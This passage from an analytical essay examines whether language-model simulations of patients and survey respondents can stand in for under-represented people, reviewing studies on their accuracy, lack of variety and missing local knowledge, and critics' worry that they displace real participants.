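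Supporters of simulated participants point out that the people missing from the data are often missing from the meetings too. United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence Models for Inclusive Participation in Policy Decision Making*, published in March 2025, proposes using AI proxies to "speak" for under-represented groups when officials make decisions. A proxy for migrant workers could state their likely concerns, or officials could use its statements to start a discussion about who had been left out. The proposal requires that stakeholders and experts be involved, that the use of AI be open, and that participants understand AI and data.

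It also recommends proxies for future generations, while conceding that nobody will ever know for sure what they would say. The case for a proxy is strongest here because no living person can report what it is like to live in 2150. An AI proxy therefore displaces nobody, and a human who speaks for the future is also guessing. But nobody can check this proxy by asking the people it represents, as officials can with migrant workers, so its views should count as arguments and not as evidence of what future generations want.

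In *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*, Steele, Strachan and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for British medical research. Researchers there often have to consult patients, but the same articulate people from majority groups tend to fill the panels, and panel members have to read dense proposals. Steele and colleagues built Panelyze, a system in which a language model plays a varied panel of patients and comments on a research plan. Researchers can use the comments to improve the plan and write clearer material before they meet real patients.

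A panel of simulated patients is a reasonable way to find jargon in a leaflet, because real patients will read the leaflet later and can object if it is still unclear. It is riskier to use the panel to decide what the research should be about, because researchers may then settle that question before real patients are involved.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Researchers can test simulated people by giving a language model the profile of someone who answered a survey, asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested eleven models this way. Differences between groups were typically only about a fifth as large in the simulated answers as in the real ones. In one survey, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than white respondents to think the government should not prioritise narrowing economic inequality. Seven of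 the models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even when the prompt included race. The models also reversed a difference between religious groups and overstated one between income groups.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) seems to have found the opposite. In a large American survey, people's political views accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but in the simulated answers they accounted for 60 to 69 per cent. The paper calls this a caricature, in which a person's identity determines their opinions.

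Both findings could be true of the same simulation, because they measure different things. The share of variation that a group accounts for is:

variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

If two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, the variation between them is the square of half the gap between their averages, and the variation within them is the square of the typical spread of answers in each group.

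| | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average, first group | 40 | 48 |
| Average, second group | 60 | 52 |
| Typical spread within each group | 30 | 1.5 |
| Variation between groups | 100 | 4 |
| Variation within groups | 900 | 2.25 |
| Share that the group accounts for | 10% | 64% |

The simulated gap is a fifth of the real one, yet group membership explains far more of the variation among simulated people than it does among real people, because simulated people in the same group nearly all give the same answer. These numbers are invented, and the two papers used different questions. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies in this area commonly find a lack of variety.

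For a clinic looking for missing causes, this lack of variety may be worse than a wrong average. Perhaps two patients in twenty know why their neighbours stay away, but twenty simulated patients who all give the typical answer would be no more useful than one.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier work in which the models' errors favoured different groups, with no consistent pattern across models or topics. A clinic therefore could not measure the bias on one question and subtract it from the next, as it could if the error were constant.

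*Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites work in which simulated people were more realistic when researchers based them on interviews with real people or trained the model on survey answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) treats simulation as a way to extend a small human sample, and proposes checking the results against people whose data the model was not given. A clinic could use simulation this way to get more from twenty interviews, but it would have to do the interviews first.

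A close match with survey results may not mean that a language model has simulated the respondents. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites an argument that the model may instead be estimating the published averages directly. Similarly, a newspaper reader who remembers that 30 per cent of people feel lonely can repeat the figure without understanding loneliness.

These studies all compare opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about knowledge of causes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* mentions a finding that language models describe the spread of opinion in a group more accurately than they simulate it. A model builder who wants ideas might therefore do better to ask a language model, "Why might patients miss appointments?" than to question a simulated patient.

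### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Forrester argued that most of the knowledge that keeps an institution running is in people's heads, not in its records. Since language models learn from text and other recorded material, they could miss the same knowledge as a model fitted to a database.

But people have written down far more than any hospital's database contains. Patients describe their troubles in online forums, and researchers publish interviews with them. The bias in the health-care cost score is the best-known example of a missing cause, and published research had already described the barriers behind it. If a builder asked a current language model why equally ill patients might cost different amounts, it would very probably list these barriers within a minute, which would be part of a workshop's job.

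A language model can suggest that transport matters or that people fear the immigration authorities, but it can't supply the local details behind these problems unless someone wrote them down and the model has access to them. Otherwise, only somebody local could explain that the city withdrew a particular bus last spring or that the clinic's own staff had reported a patient.

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) shows how general knowledge can mislead. The researchers asked a language model to use published research about disasters to rank the groups that a survey after a hurricane would probably miss. They then compared its ranking with an actual survey in Florida after Hurricane Milton. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The model correctly predicted too few Hispanic respondents. It ranked Black people as the most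 under-represented group, but their share was within a percentage point of the correct figure. The survey had too few people on high incomes and twice as many disabled people as it should have, probably because of who signs up for online surveys.

Izadbakhsh and colleagues found a similar contrast between two diagrams of why birth rates change. Experts drew one in group sessions, and it reflected the local social and political setting. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced the other, which emphasised worldwide trends such as education and the growth of cities. This is weak evidence because the prompt did not name a country, which invited a general answer. A newer model with a detailed local brief might have come much closer to the experts' diagram.

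The researchers merged the diagrams and had ChatGPT revise the result using only a collection of publications, with a supporting passage for each change. Requiring these passages reduces the risk of invented links, and the revision added some loops that the experts had missed. But a true link that nobody has studied has no supporting passage, so a team that required one for every link would delete the knowledge it had held the sessions to collect. In this study, a panel of experts reviewed the final diagram.

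To test fairly whether a language model misses unwritten knowledge, researchers could ask residents and the model for the same number of possible causes, say twenty, before anyone collects new data. Suppose later data support ten of the residents' causes. The worry about unwritten knowledge would look exaggerated if the model had named eight or nine of those ten, including some that nobody had written about, and justified if it had named only the two already in the literature. The lists have to be the same length because a model that named 500 causes would probably include all ten, but no clinic could investigate 500.

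### What would people lose?

In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, an opinion piece in a medical journal, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) raise objections to simulated patients that no accuracy test could settle. Three of the writers work in patient involvement in Britain, and the fourth is a member of the public. They wrote it partly in response to Panelyze, and they name four risks: distorted answers, unrepresentative training data, the displacement of patients, and less learning.

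The last two would remain even if a simulation were perfectly accurate. Lammons and colleagues see involvement as a relationship that changes both sides. Patients gain confidence and some influence over research that affects them, and researchers find out that they have been asking the wrong question. A simulated patient gains nothing, has no rights to defend, and cannot complain to a journalist when researchers ignore it. This matters most when an organisation opposes a group's view rather than merely overlooking it, because the organisation can keep changing the prompt until the simulated patients agree.

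Lammons and colleagues also say that Steele and colleagues do not clearly describe a substantive role for real patients in designing or evaluating Panelyze. A tool meant to represent missing people could at least have involved some of them. Steele and colleagues present it as a first step before human involvement, but Lammons and colleagues fear that overstretched organisations will go no further than the tool. They offer no data on how people use such tools, but their prediction is plausible because many organisations already treat consultation as a formality.

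Under their moderate checklist, researchers should put any question that a person could answer from lived experience to at least one such person. They should also check any AI-generated quotation with a patient before relying on it, and be open about where they used AI. Asking one person is better than asking none, but it is a low standard, because a single patient is unlikely to know about a cause that few people have noticed.

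Lammons and colleagues are more hopeful about using AI to help people take part. It can translate between languages almost instantly, caption meetings for deaf participants, describe pictures for blind participants and help neurodivergent people prepare what they want to say. A clinic could use it to interview a patient who speaks little English and has never been able to join a workshop, though a human interpreter should check the parts of the interview that are used in the model.
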